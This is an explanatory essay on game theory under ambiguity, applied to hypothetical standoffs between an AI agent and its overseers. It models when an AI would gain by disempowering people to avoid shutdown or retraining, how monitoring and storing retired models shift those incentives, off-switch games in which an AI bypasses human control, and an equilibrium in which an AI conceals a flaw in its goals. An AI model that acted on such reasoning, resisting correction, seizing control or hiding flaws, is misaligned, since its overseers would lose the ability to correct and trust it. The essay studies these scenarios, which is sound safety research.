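# Equilibria under ambiguity in standoffs between an AI agent and its human overseers

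## Ambiguity and how to value a choice without trusted probabilities

Equilibrium under ambiguity is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes players who have some idea of what their opponents will do but do not fully trust it, and take that distrust into account when they choose. Economists have worked on the concept since the 1990s, applying it mainly to competing firms and occasionally to peace negotiations.

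A similar situation could arise between an advanced AI agent and its overseers, meaning the people and institutions able to shut it down, retrain it or resist it. If the agent's goals differed from theirs, it might consider trying to disempower them, and the result would depend on how quickly they responded. The overseers might consider shutting the agent down, and the case for doing so would depend on what it would do if left running. Nobody has observed such standoffs often enough to know how frequently each response occurs. This lack of trusted probabilities could make both sides more careful, or it could push one of them to move first. The relevant theory comes from economics. The AI examples and their numbers illustrate that theory and are not results that economists have proved about AI.

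A theory of the standoff first needs a rule for valuing a single option when the chooser has no probability worth standing behind.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can put numbers on the chances, from a deeper uncertainty where they cannot. He had in mind unique events and once-and-for-all decisions, which is a fair description of an AI takeover attempt. Many later theorists thought the distinction idle, since a person's bets reveal probabilities whether or not the person has any statistics. Leonard Savage gave this view its standard form in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency axioms acts as though they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility, the average of the payoffs weighted by those probabilities. (Payoffs here measure how much the chooser values an outcome.)

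Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can win $100 by betting on its colour. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

Many of the people Ellsberg asked chose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. These choices are natural enough, because each picks the bet with known odds (one in three for red, two in three for "black or yellow"). But if r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, whatever the size of the prize.

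Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and some respondents kept to the axioms. He was impressed that many sophisticated people stood by their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg argued that these people were reacting to how little they knew about the odds, and he called this quality of their information ambiguity. Ambiguity is high when evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. His examples include the results of research and development and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent". The second is an example of strategic ambiguity, a player's ambiguity about what the other player will do. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007) add rogue states and the impact of new technologies as further cases where there is no obvious reason why anyone should know the probabilities.

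Ellsberg also proposed a rule that scores an option by a weighted average of two numbers, the best estimate of its expected payoff and the worst expected payoff that still looks reasonable. The less confidence you have in the estimate, the more weight the worst case gets. If winning is worth 6 and the estimate gets a weight of one quarter, the bet on red scores 2 and the bet on black 0.5, while "red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4, so the rule reproduces the common choices.

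Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. The reply he imagined was that the estimate rests on very little, so when the stakes are high it makes sense to pick options whose value does not depend much on the estimate being right. He did not claim that this reply settled the matter. It is also an open question whether a highly capable AI would side with the objection or the reply.

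He concluded that a cautious rule of this kind makes people more likely to choose the familiar course of action, because they think they know its odds. In a standoff, the rule would make an AI or its overseers more likely to leave each other alone only if that were the option whose results they could predict.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Suppose the agent can either strike, meaning try to disempower the overseers, or restrain, meaning not try. A strike is worth 100 to it if the overseers respond too slowly and 10 if they respond in time. Restraint is worth a certain 50, a simplification that no longer holds once the overseers can strike too. The agent's best guess is a 60% chance of a slow response, so the expected payoff of striking is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, and an agent that trusted this guess would strike.

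Now suppose that the agent does not trust the guess. A capacity can represent such a belief. Like a probability, it gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and it never gives an event a smaller value than another event contained in it. But its values for an event and the event's opposite need not add up to 1, as probabilities must. Let the agent's capacity be 0.4 for "slow" and 0.3 for "in time". These add up to 0.7, and the 0.3 missing from the total reflects the agent's doubt.

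Ordinary averaging breaks down here, since the weights do not sum to one. The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, gets around this by ranking the payoffs from best to worst. Each payoff receives the capacity of "this or better" minus the capacity of "strictly better". In the example:

- The payoff of 100 gets the capacity of "slow", which is 0.4.
- The payoff of 10 gets what remains, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

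The value of striking is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, which is below 50, so the agent restrains itself. The economist David Schmeidler built a theory of choice called Choquet expected utility on this calculation in 1989.

All of the missing 0.3 went to the bad outcome. The same happens with the opposite bet, a gamble worth 100 if the overseers respond in time and 10 if they are slow, which has a value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. With ordinary probabilities, the values of the two gambles would add up to 110, but here they add up to 83. The agent dislikes both sides of the same bet because it does not trust the probabilities and so gives extra weight to the worst outcome. This is called ambiguity aversion.

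The number 46 can also be read as a worst case. The capacity allows any probability of a slow response from 0.4 to 0.7, and 46 is the expected payoff at 0.4, the least favourable of them. Schmeidler showed that the two readings agree whenever a capacity is convex, as *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2013) recounts. With two possible events, convex means that their capacities add up to one or less.

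### The neo-additive rule

General capacities are unwieldy. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper point out that a capacity over n possible moves can involve 2ⁿ numbers, against n − 1 for a probability distribution. Most work on games with optimistic as well as pessimistic players uses a simpler kind, the neo-additive capacity, which Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, introduced. It needs only n + 1 numbers: an ordinary probability distribution π, a degree of ambiguity δ between 0 and 1 that measures distrust in π, and a share α of that distrust that the player resolves pessimistically. The value of an option is then

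V = δα · (worst payoff) + δ(1 − α) · (best payoff) + (1 − δ) · (expected payoff under π).

The product δα, written w, is the extra weight on the worst outcome. The formula is based on a capacity that assigns the value δ(1 − α) + (1 − δ)π to every event that is neither impossible nor certain. With π = 0.6 for a slow response, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the capacity is 0.4 for "slow" and 0.3 for "in time", which matches the agent's capacity from before. The formula also gives the same value as before, 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 64 = 46.

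Several older rules are special cases. When δ = 0, only the expected payoff counts. When δ = 1, the player ignores π and averages the worst and best payoffs, a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed. If α is also 1, only the worst payoff counts, which gives the maxmin rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The same strike has a very different value under each rule.

| Rule | δ | α | Value of striking | Choice against a sure 50 |
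|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | any | 64 | strike |
| Neo-additive, mostly pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 46 | restrain |
| Neo-additive, wholly pessimistic | 0.5 | 1 | 37 | restrain |
| Hurwicz's rule | 1 | 0.8 | 28 | restrain |
| Maxmin | 1 | 1 | 10 | restrain |
| Hurwicz's rule, wholly optimistic | 1 | 0 | 100 | strike |

*Worst-case expected utility* (2015) derives the wholly pessimistic case as the behaviour of someone who adds one unforeseen event to the list of possibilities, assumes it would bring the worst result on the list, and then maximises expected utility as usual. In this interpretation, δ is the probability of the unforeseen event.

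More ambiguity lowers the value of a bet with two possible payoffs only if α is larger than the estimated chance of the bad outcome. In the table that chance is 0.4, so more ambiguity makes the bet less attractive to an agent with α = 0.8.

Now suppose the strike is a long shot, with a 5% chance of a slow response, and restraint is worth only 20, perhaps because the agent expects retraining soon. The expected payoff of striking is 14.5, so an agent that trusted its estimate would hold back. The agent with δ = 0.5 and α = 0.8 treats the 5% chance as though it were 12.5%, values the strike at 21.25, and goes ahead. Ambiguity leads it to strike even though it is mostly pessimistic. Chateauneuf and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why one person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. So a claim that ambiguity deters an AI from striking depends on α being high, and for long shots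 α has to be very high.

The notation here differs from that of the original papers. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper write γ for δα, which they call the degree of pessimism, and λ for δ(1 − α), the degree of optimism. In the published version of the founding paper, by Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), α is the optimistic share, whereas here it is the pessimistic share.

The rule also cannot explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn. All four of his bets have the same best payoff and the same worst payoff, so the first two terms of the formula are identical across them and only the expected payoffs can separate them. But no probabilities fit the choices. Webb (2015), in *Piecewise Additivity for Nonexpected Utility*, acknowledges the problem and mentions a common repair, letting people's attitudes vary with the source of uncertainty. Kajii, Kojima and Ui (2007), in *Coextrema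 Additive Operators*, instead use a broader family of capacities in which optimism and pessimism can attach to particular events rather than the whole range of possibilities. The gap probably matters little for the standoff, because the urn mixes known odds with unknown ones, while everything an opponent might do is ambiguous.

The two main alternatives both start from a set of probability distributions. Alpha-maxmin averages the worst and best expected payoffs across the set, with weight α on the worst. The smooth model gives each distribution its own probability, passes the expected payoffs through a curve that penalises low ones more than it rewards high ones, and averages the results using those probabilities. Kajii and colleagues note that the neo-additive rule is a special case of alpha-maxmin. In the first example, the set contains every probability of a slow response from 0.3 to 0.8,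 the expected payoffs run from 37 to 82, and 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 82 is again 46.

The special case is preferable because it separates how much ambiguity a player faces from how the player reacts to it. Eichberger and Kelsey argue that in the general alpha-maxmin model the same choices can fit more than one set of distributions and more than one α, and that the smooth model requires a second kind of preference to identify the player's attitude to ambiguity. Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that choices uniquely determine δ, α and π when beliefs are neo-additive.

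Their proof needs at least three events that matter to the player, though, and a standoff in which the other side can only strike or restrain has two. The agent with the capacities 0.4 and 0.3 could be the one described above, or a wholly pessimistic agent with δ = 0.3 and a best guess of 4/7 for a slow response. Both would assign the same value to any given bet on the overseers' response, so someone watching their choices could not tell them apart without some independent idea of what the agent expects its overseers to do. Game theory can help supply that idea.

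### Best responses, dominance and Nash equilibrium

In a game, the opponent's possible moves take the place of the colours in the urn. *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2019) sets up the problem this way, giving each player a capacity over what the others may do. A best response is a move with the highest value given the player's belief, whether that belief is a probability or a capacity. The agent's best response was restraint when it valued a strike at 46 and striking when it trusted its estimate.

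One move strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. If striking strictly dominates restraint, its worst, best and expected payoffs are all higher, so a player using the neo-additive rule prefers to strike for every δ and α, however pessimistic the player is. Ambiguity can change behaviour only where the better move depends on what the other side does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own move. If players randomise, no player could gain by changing only its own probabilities. The usual justification assumes that each player predicts the other correctly and is completely confident in the prediction. An AI and its overseers facing each other for the first time would have little basis for that confidence.

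Equilibrium under ambiguity only partly relaxes the assumption. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper still derive the prediction, π, from the game and from what each player knows about the other's preferences. But they take as given how much a player distrusts that prediction and how the player reacts to that distrust.

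## The standoff as a game between an AI and its overseers

In the earlier example, the agent was certain to get 50 if it held back. Once its overseers can also choose, that payoff is no longer certain, because they may shut down an agent that was doing nothing against them.

Suppose each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to strike or hold back. The overseers strike if they shut the AI down, retrain it or bring it under total control, and the AI strikes if it does anything that leaves people unable to stop it. Each player has four possible payoffs, one for each combination of choices, and these payoffs can differ between the two players.

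| Player's own move | Opponent restrains | Opponent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | P | S |
| Strike | F | W |

The letters can be read as peace, first strike, war and surprise. The choice between the moves depends on two differences. F − P is the predatory incentive, the gain from striking an opponent who would have left you alone. W − S is the preemptive incentive, the gain from striking an opponent who is about to strike you.

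### Salib and Goldstein's state of nature

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, assigns numbers to these payoffs. It calls the moves "attack" and "ignore", and it calls the default legal situation the state of nature, because the law gives an AI neither rights nor duties. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will, which would stop it from pursuing its own goals. The developer usually has good reason to do so, since an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. The AI's conflict is with humans in general, because others, including governments, would come to the owner's aid. Salib and Goldstein expect attacks to be all-out, because the victim of a limited attack could regroup and hit back.

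Their payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first.

| | Overseers strike | Overseers restrain |
|---|---|---|
| AI strikes | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI restrains | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The predatory incentive is 2000 and the preemptive incentive is 1000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, even though it gives the two sides a combined payoff of 2000, compared with 6000 under peace.

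The numbers rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker takes over resources that the victim would have used. Attacks also use up value through the cost of weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. Offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to be attacked and forced to defend. Two attacks destroy more value than one attack does.

The advantage of offence puts W above S, but the four assumptions don't put F above P, because an attacker's losses could outweigh its gains. If a lone attacker keeps everything that survives, F is larger than P only when the attack destroys less than half of the 6000 available. Salib and Goldstein's figure of 5000 for F implies that the attack destroys a sixth. An attack that wrecked the power stations and chip factories an AI depends on could easily destroy more than half of what the AI cares about, in which case the AI would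 do better not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could also model the state of nature as an assurance game or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best-known model of such situations and the hardest to escape. The second is a good reason to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma, but not evidence that one will occur. They also restrict the model to AIs of moderate power, a wide range around human level, because people can switch off a weaker AI and a much stronger one might have nothing to fear from humans.

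### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance and chicken

Standoffs can be classified by the signs of the two incentives. The table below uses Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, and each of the other examples changes one of those payoffs for both players.

| Class | F − P | W − S | Example (P, F, W, S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | positive | 3000, 5000, 1000, 0 | both strike |
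| Assurance game | negative | positive | 3000, 2000, 1000, 0 | both restrain, or both strike |
| Chicken | positive | negative | 3000, 5000, 1000, 1500 | one strikes and the other restrains |

If both incentives are negative, restraint is always better and there is no standoff to speak of.

Beliefs about the opponent do not matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where striking is dominant. They do in the other two classes. If q is the probability that the opponent strikes, the expected gain from striking is

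(1 − q)(F − P) + q(W − S).

In the assurance example this is positive when q is above one half, so a player strikes because it fears the other side will. In the chicken example it is positive when q is below 0.8, so a player strikes if it thinks the other side is likely enough to hold back. A rise in q therefore makes a player more aggressive in an assurance game and less aggressive in chicken.

Which class a real AI and its overseers fall into depends partly on the AI's predatory incentive, which depends mostly on how much it needs people. An AI that relies on human staff to keep its data centres powered and repaired has little to gain from disempowering them, though it might still prefer a fight to being shut down, which is the assurance pattern. F goes up once machines can do the maintenance. P also matters, because if the AI expects its overseers to retrain it soon anyway, peace is worth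 little to it and even a damaging takeover may look better.

The overseers' predatory incentive depends on what they would lose by shutting the AI down. If nothing else can do its work, they would rather keep it running as long as it behaves, but if a better-aligned replacement is ready, they would rather switch.

In Chicken, each player would rather yield to an opponent who fights than fight back. An AI could have this preference if its overseers store the models they retire and might run them again, but would destroy one that resisted. It is harder to imagine the overseers having it, because they would have to consider a takeover less bad if they did not resist it.

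The two sides can also have different kinds of payoffs. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a legal right against deletion. Overseers could still exploit such an AI by making it work almost entirely for them. The AI would get 1500 from submitting to this and 1000 from fighting, while the overseers would get 3500 from exploiting it and 3000 from leaving it alone. This gives the AI the payoffs of chicken, while the overseers still have those of a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, the overseers exploit the AI and it submits.

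This peace is fragile. If a lone attack in the original game is worth 3999 instead of 5000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right can bring peace. The AI would submit only if it received more than 1000, and if the overseers gave up that much, they would no longer prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein favour contract rights for AIs instead, partly because they also doubt that people would keep a promise when only people lose by keeping it.

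### Saklakov's model of confrontation

Salib and Goldstein chose their payoffs by hand. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) instead calculates the AI's payoffs from a small model of its future.

The AI earns a reward r in every period in which it runs. In each period the overseers shut it down with probability p, and after that it earns nothing. It values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now, where γ is a number below 1 that measures its patience. If it never resists, it can expect r / (1 − γ(1 − p)) in total. Alternatively, it can confront the overseers straight away. This costs it C, and that period's reward as well, but from the next period on nobody can shut it down, so it collects γr / (1 − γ) − C. The incentive to confront is the difference between the two:

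Δ = γr / (1 − γ) − C − r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Suppose a patient AI has γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown per period, a reward of 1 per period and a confrontation cost of 1. Confrontation is worth 99 − 1 = 98 and cooperation about 50.25, so Δ is about 47.75. The 1% risk recurs in every period, which roughly halves the reward the AI can expect. This AI would confront its overseers at any cost below 48.75, or almost 49 periods' worth of reward. The highest acceptable cost is much lower for less patient AIs. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it is about 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the AI would not confront its overseers even at zero cost.

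Saklakov then lets the overseers choose between trusting the AI and preempting it, and argues that no stable peace exists when Δ is zero or more. In that case, the AI loses nothing by fighting if the overseers trust it. The overseers foresee this and shut the AI down first. The AI foresees the shutdown, so it has no reason to cooperate. When Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

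Here Δ is the AI's F − P. Most of the theorem follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium, because mutual restraint cannot be an equilibrium if either side gains by breaking it. The case of Δ = 0 is less clear. An indifferent AI gains nothing by switching to a fight, so mutual restraint does meet the usual definition. Saklakov excludes it, arguing that an indifferent AI might attack anyway and that the overseers would not take the chance.

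The fixed shutdown probability is a bigger problem. Saklakov notes that p could come from a policy the humans choose, but he keeps it constant, so overseers who "trust" the AI still have a 1% chance of shutting it down in every period. If trust meant never shutting it down, p would be 0 and the formula would reduce to Δ = −(r + C), which is negative however easy the takeover. In this model, the AI gains only safety from shutdown by taking over, so it has no reason to fight people who would never shut it down. The overseers also prefer peace to a needless shutdown, so with p at 0 the standoff would be an assurance game with a peaceful equilibrium. Overseers may well be unable to promise never to retire a product. Saklakov's gloomier conclusion could then stand, but it would depend on the lack of such a promise as well as on the AI's goals.

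### Success odds that depend on the response

To keep the analysis simple, Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but mentions that strong enough controls could make Δ negative by making success unlikely. If a takeover succeeds with probability x and failure leaves the AI with nothing, confrontation in the example with γ = 0.99 is worth 99x − 1, which beats cooperation only if x is above about 52%.

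The AI's chance of success, x, depends on what the overseers are doing when its attempt begins. Let a be its chance against overseers who are holding back, and b its lower chance against overseers who are already moving to shut it down. If the overseers move to shut it down with probability q, then x = (1 − q)a + qb. With a at 80% and b at 10%, x could be anything from 10% to 80%, depending on q.

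An AI might know a and b fairly well, perhaps from studying the monitoring system and the off switch. It may still have no probability of success that it trusts, because it does not know what the overseers will do. Its ambiguity about success is then strategic ambiguity, which the theory of games under ambiguity can handle.

The same substitution gives the payoffs of the standoff. F becomes 99a − 1 and W becomes 99b − 1. P stays at 50.25, assuming that overseers who hold back now may still retire the AI later at the old rate of 1% per period. S is 0 if a shutdown is final and higher if the AI can expect someone to run it again. These figures are illustrative and rounded to whole numbers.

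| Success if overseers restrain (a) | Success if overseers strike (b) | S | F − P | W − S | AI's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 28 | 9 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 10% | 0 | −12 | 9 | assurance |
| 80% | 10% | 20 | 28 | −11 | chicken |

Security that works even when nobody is on alert lowers a, and in this example turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game once a drops below 52%. Storing the AI instead of deleting it raises S and produces a game of chicken.

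The AI with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs strikes whatever it believes about q, even though its chance of success is completely ambiguous. If the overseers strike, a takeover attempt will probably fail, but holding back will certainly end in shutdown. In the earlier example, doubt about success was enough to stop the agent only because restraint had a guaranteed payoff.

The substitution has limits. Nobody has attempted a takeover of this kind, so a and b may also be ambiguous, for reasons unrelated to anyone's choice. The single action "strike" also covers very different responses, from restarting one server to cutting off data centres across a country. The overseers face a similar uncertainty about the AI, since the success of a shutdown depends on whether the AI has prepared to resist it.

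### Games in which the AI has reasons to defer

The AIs in these models have their own goals and care about people only as obstacles or resources. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an AI that wants what its human wants but is unsure what that is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the AI off.

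Suppose the AI thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the AI waits and leaves the off switch alone, a human who knows her own preferences will allow the plan in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the AI never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

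The AI has no reason to wait if the human's decision has nothing to do with the merits of the plan. If the human decides by coin flip whether to press the switch, waiting is worth 1, half as much as acting, so the AI would rather act. Saklakov's p describes a shutdown of this kind, which gives the AI no information about its plan, and his AI has a goal of its own that no human decision could correct. A human who makes mistakes is an intermediate case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

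An AI can have reason not to defer to its overseer even when both want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an AI that has to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of the operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. Running matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system is worth −1, running new code on the old system is worth −5, and refusing to run the code is worth 0. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. If the AI always asks, the human does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises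 to 1.75. Under the best joint plan, the AI therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch. The paper also finds cases in which giving the human more information makes the AI defer less.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to repeated decisions. At each step, the AI chooses to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever the AI gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human is no worse off. The proof requires that one shared function track what either player gains by changing its own behaviour, and that the human get no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same rewards.

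Overman and Bayati added lava to a simulated grid after an AI had been trained on it, then trained the AI and a simulated overseer on shared rewards. Near the lava, the AI learned to ask and the overseer learned to oversee, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. They also tested the approach on tasks with email, payments and other tools, but language models played both the AI and the overseer.

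Assuming shared rewards removes most of the standoff. If both sides have the same payoffs, the AI's payoff from disempowering restrained overseers, F, equals the overseers' payoff from being disempowered, S, and is below P as long as the overseers prefer peace. Overman and Bayati allow for small private differences in reward. If these are at most κ per step, the human's loss when the AI gains by acting alone is at most 4κ / (1 − γ). This bound is 400κ at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the AI's goals drift. Overman and Bayati intend the model for passive loss of control, where people rely on an AI too much or cannot keep up with it, and leave deliberate subversion by an AI to other work.

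### One player on each side, with known payoffs

Salib and Goldstein treat "humans" and "AIs" as single players, as models of war usually treat states. They defend this for the AI side by arguing that copies of one system with identical goals might coordinate well enough to count as one decision maker, and that the first highly capable AI may crowd out investment in others. The second point looks weak in 2026, because several companies are releasing models of similar strength within months of each other.

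Their own account of the human side makes it hard to treat humans as a single player. The company that owns the AI gets the benefit of replacing it, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on everyone else. The company could therefore have a positive predatory incentive while the public has a negative one, and no single set of payoffs describes both. Saklakov similarly describes factions that want to keep an AI running for commercial or strategic advantage while others want it off. He conjectures, without proof, that one AI with a nonnegative incentive to confront would be enough to destabilise a world with several AIs.

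An AI finds it harder to predict the response of several overseers than of one, and events in the United States in 2026 show how hard it can be. In early June an executive order set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and disclaimed any power to create mandatory licensing. Some of those involved had pushed to make the framework mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks later the government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the government was lifting the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

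*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, traced the decision to a report from Amazon, apparently about a way around the models' safeguards, and criticised the lack of formal testing or an agreed threshold behind the decision. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but kept it private. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare, and it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it.

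The episode is only indirect evidence about a standoff, because the government was responding to a company's product rather than to an AI's bid for power. Still, published rules are among the few things an AI could use to estimate what its overseers will do, and in June they were a poor guide. Anyone who had estimated p from the text of the executive order would have set it too low.

The premise that each side knows the other's payoffs is no more reliable. Saklakov's theorem depends on it, yet he also argues that checking whether a complex AI's Δ is negative may take more computation than anyone has. He warns that overseers who only suspect an AI would have reason to shut it down first, even if it had no wish to fight.

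Equilibrium under ambiguity still requires each player to know the opponent's payoffs, because the prediction that each player distrusts is derived from them. Overseers who cannot tell whether their AI has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or of an assurance game do not know which prediction to start from, since the predicted behaviour differs between the two games.

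## What counts as an equilibrium when beliefs are ambiguous

In the chicken example from the last section, each side is indifferent between striking and holding back when it thinks the other will strike with probability 0.8. One Nash equilibrium therefore has each side striking at random with probability 0.8, though a government seems unlikely to decide at random whether to shut down an AI.

Game theorists also read such an equilibrium as a description of beliefs, and Lo (1995) starts from this reading in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*. The 0.8 is what each side believes about the other, and neither side randomizes. These beliefs must be consistent, meaning that any move a player gives positive probability must be a best response for the opponent, given what the opponent believes. Both moves meet this condition here because neither is better than the other at 0.8. If the AI's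 belief made striking strictly better for it, overseers who knew that belief could no longer give any probability to restraint by the AI.

The support of a belief is the set of moves to which it gives positive probability. A Nash equilibrium between two players is then a pair of beliefs in which each belief's support contains only best responses of the other player. Extending this definition to ambiguous beliefs requires replacing probabilities with capacities and choosing a definition of support for a capacity. The replacement is routine, but most of the disagreement in this literature comes from the choice of definition.

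### Dow and Werlang's definition

*Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) gives the standard definition. Each of two players has a convex capacity over the other's moves and picks a move with the highest Choquet expected utility. A support of a capacity is a smallest set of moves whose complement has capacity zero. A pair of capacities is an equilibrium if each capacity has a support that contains only best responses for the player whose moves it describes.

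Dow and Werlang proved that such an equilibrium exists in every two-player game with finitely many moves, for any degree of uncertainty. They measured uncertainty about an event as one minus the sum of the capacities of the event and its complement. Coimbra-Lisboa, in a later paper also titled *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, points out that their proof keeps this value the same for all events. In 2000 Massimo Marinacci proved existence when the value varies from event to event, using a different definition of support. Whether the value can vary does not matter when the opponent can only strike or restrain, since there is then only one value to set.

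The definition allows behaviour that ordinary game theory rules out. A move is rationalizable if it is a best response to some probabilities over the opponent's moves, where those moves must themselves be rationalizable. A revised version of the paper, Dow and Werlang (1993), showed by example that players can end up with maxmin play, the choice with the best worst case, even when it is not rationalizable. The first version, Dow and Werlang (1992), presented two definitions of equilibrium, only one of which gave this result.

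In a small AI example that works the same way, an AI has found a flaw in its own goals and can report it or stay silent. The overseers' policy is either to repair AIs that report flaws or to delete them, and the AI does not know which. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Overseers repair | Overseers delete |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports | 10, 10 | −90, 5 |
| AI stays silent | 9, 4 | 9, 3 |

Assume that a deletion policy leaves the overseers worse off even if this AI stays silent, because they lose other useful models. Repair is then strictly better for them whatever the AI does. An AI that knows this should expect repair and report the flaw. Silence would be a best response only if the AI believed the chance of deletion was at least 1%, but no rational overseer would choose deletion, so silence is not rationalizable.

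If the AI now assigns a capacity of 0.98 to repair and 0 to deletion, its support contains only repair, because the complement, deletion, has capacity zero. But the remaining 0.02 is assigned to the worst outcome, so reporting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, less than the 9 from silence. The AI therefore stays silent. The overseers expect silence, and their best response is repair. Each side's support contains only best responses by the other side, so this is an equilibrium in Dow and Werlang's sense. The AI conceals a flaw that the overseers would have repaired, even though it expected them to do so.

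### What it means to believe in a move

If an event has an ordinary probability of zero, the player would pay nothing for a ticket that wins if the event happens, and the event has no effect on any of the player's choices. With capacities, the first can be true without the second. The AI above gives deletion a capacity of zero, so it would pay nothing for a ticket that wins if the overseers delete. But it also values a ticket that wins if they repair at less than the full prize, so the possibility of deletion still affects its choices.

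Whether the AI's silence counts as an equilibrium depends on which of the two properties moves outside the support must have. The literature contains three main answers.

- Dow and Werlang ask only that the moves left out have capacity zero between them. A support of this kind always exists, but there may be more than one.
- Marinacci's support is the set of moves with positive capacity. It is unique, but it may be empty.
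- Lo represents a belief by a set of probability distributions and includes every move that has positive probability under at least one of them. A move outside this support has no effect on the player's choices.

The table shows how they differ for three possible beliefs about the overseers.

| Capacity of repair | Capacity of deletion | Dow and Werlang | Marinacci | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | repair | repair | both |
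| 0.4 | 0.3 | both | both | both |
| 0 | 0 | repair alone, or deletion alone | empty | both |

The last row describes total ignorance. Eichberger and Kelsey prove that, for convex capacities, Marinacci's support consists of the moves that have positive probability under every distribution the capacity allows. It coincides with Dow and Werlang's support whenever theirs is unique, which Eichberger and Kelsey treat as a reason to use Marinacci's.

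Lo's rule is much stricter because it requires every action in the support of a player's beliefs to be a best response for the other player. In the reporting game, the capacity of 0.98 allows distributions in which the overseers delete with a probability of up to 2%. Deletion is therefore in Lo's support, but it is not a best response for the overseers, so the equilibrium fails. Under Lo's rule, the AI has to be certain of repair, so it reports the flaw.

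This strictness keeps the predictions close to Nash. Lo proves that in a two-player game every equilibrium of his kind contains a Nash equilibrium. One can pick a single distribution from each player's set so that the two form a Nash equilibrium, and any move that was a best response to the whole set is also a best response to that distribution. Somebody who saw only the moves in a single game could not tell ambiguity-averse players from ordinary ones. Ambiguity is ruled out entirely if the game has just one Nash equilibrium and each player would lose by departing from it, or if repeatedly deleting strictly dominated moves leaves a single outcome. It can survive where a player is indifferent between moves, since the opponent then cannot work out which one to expect.

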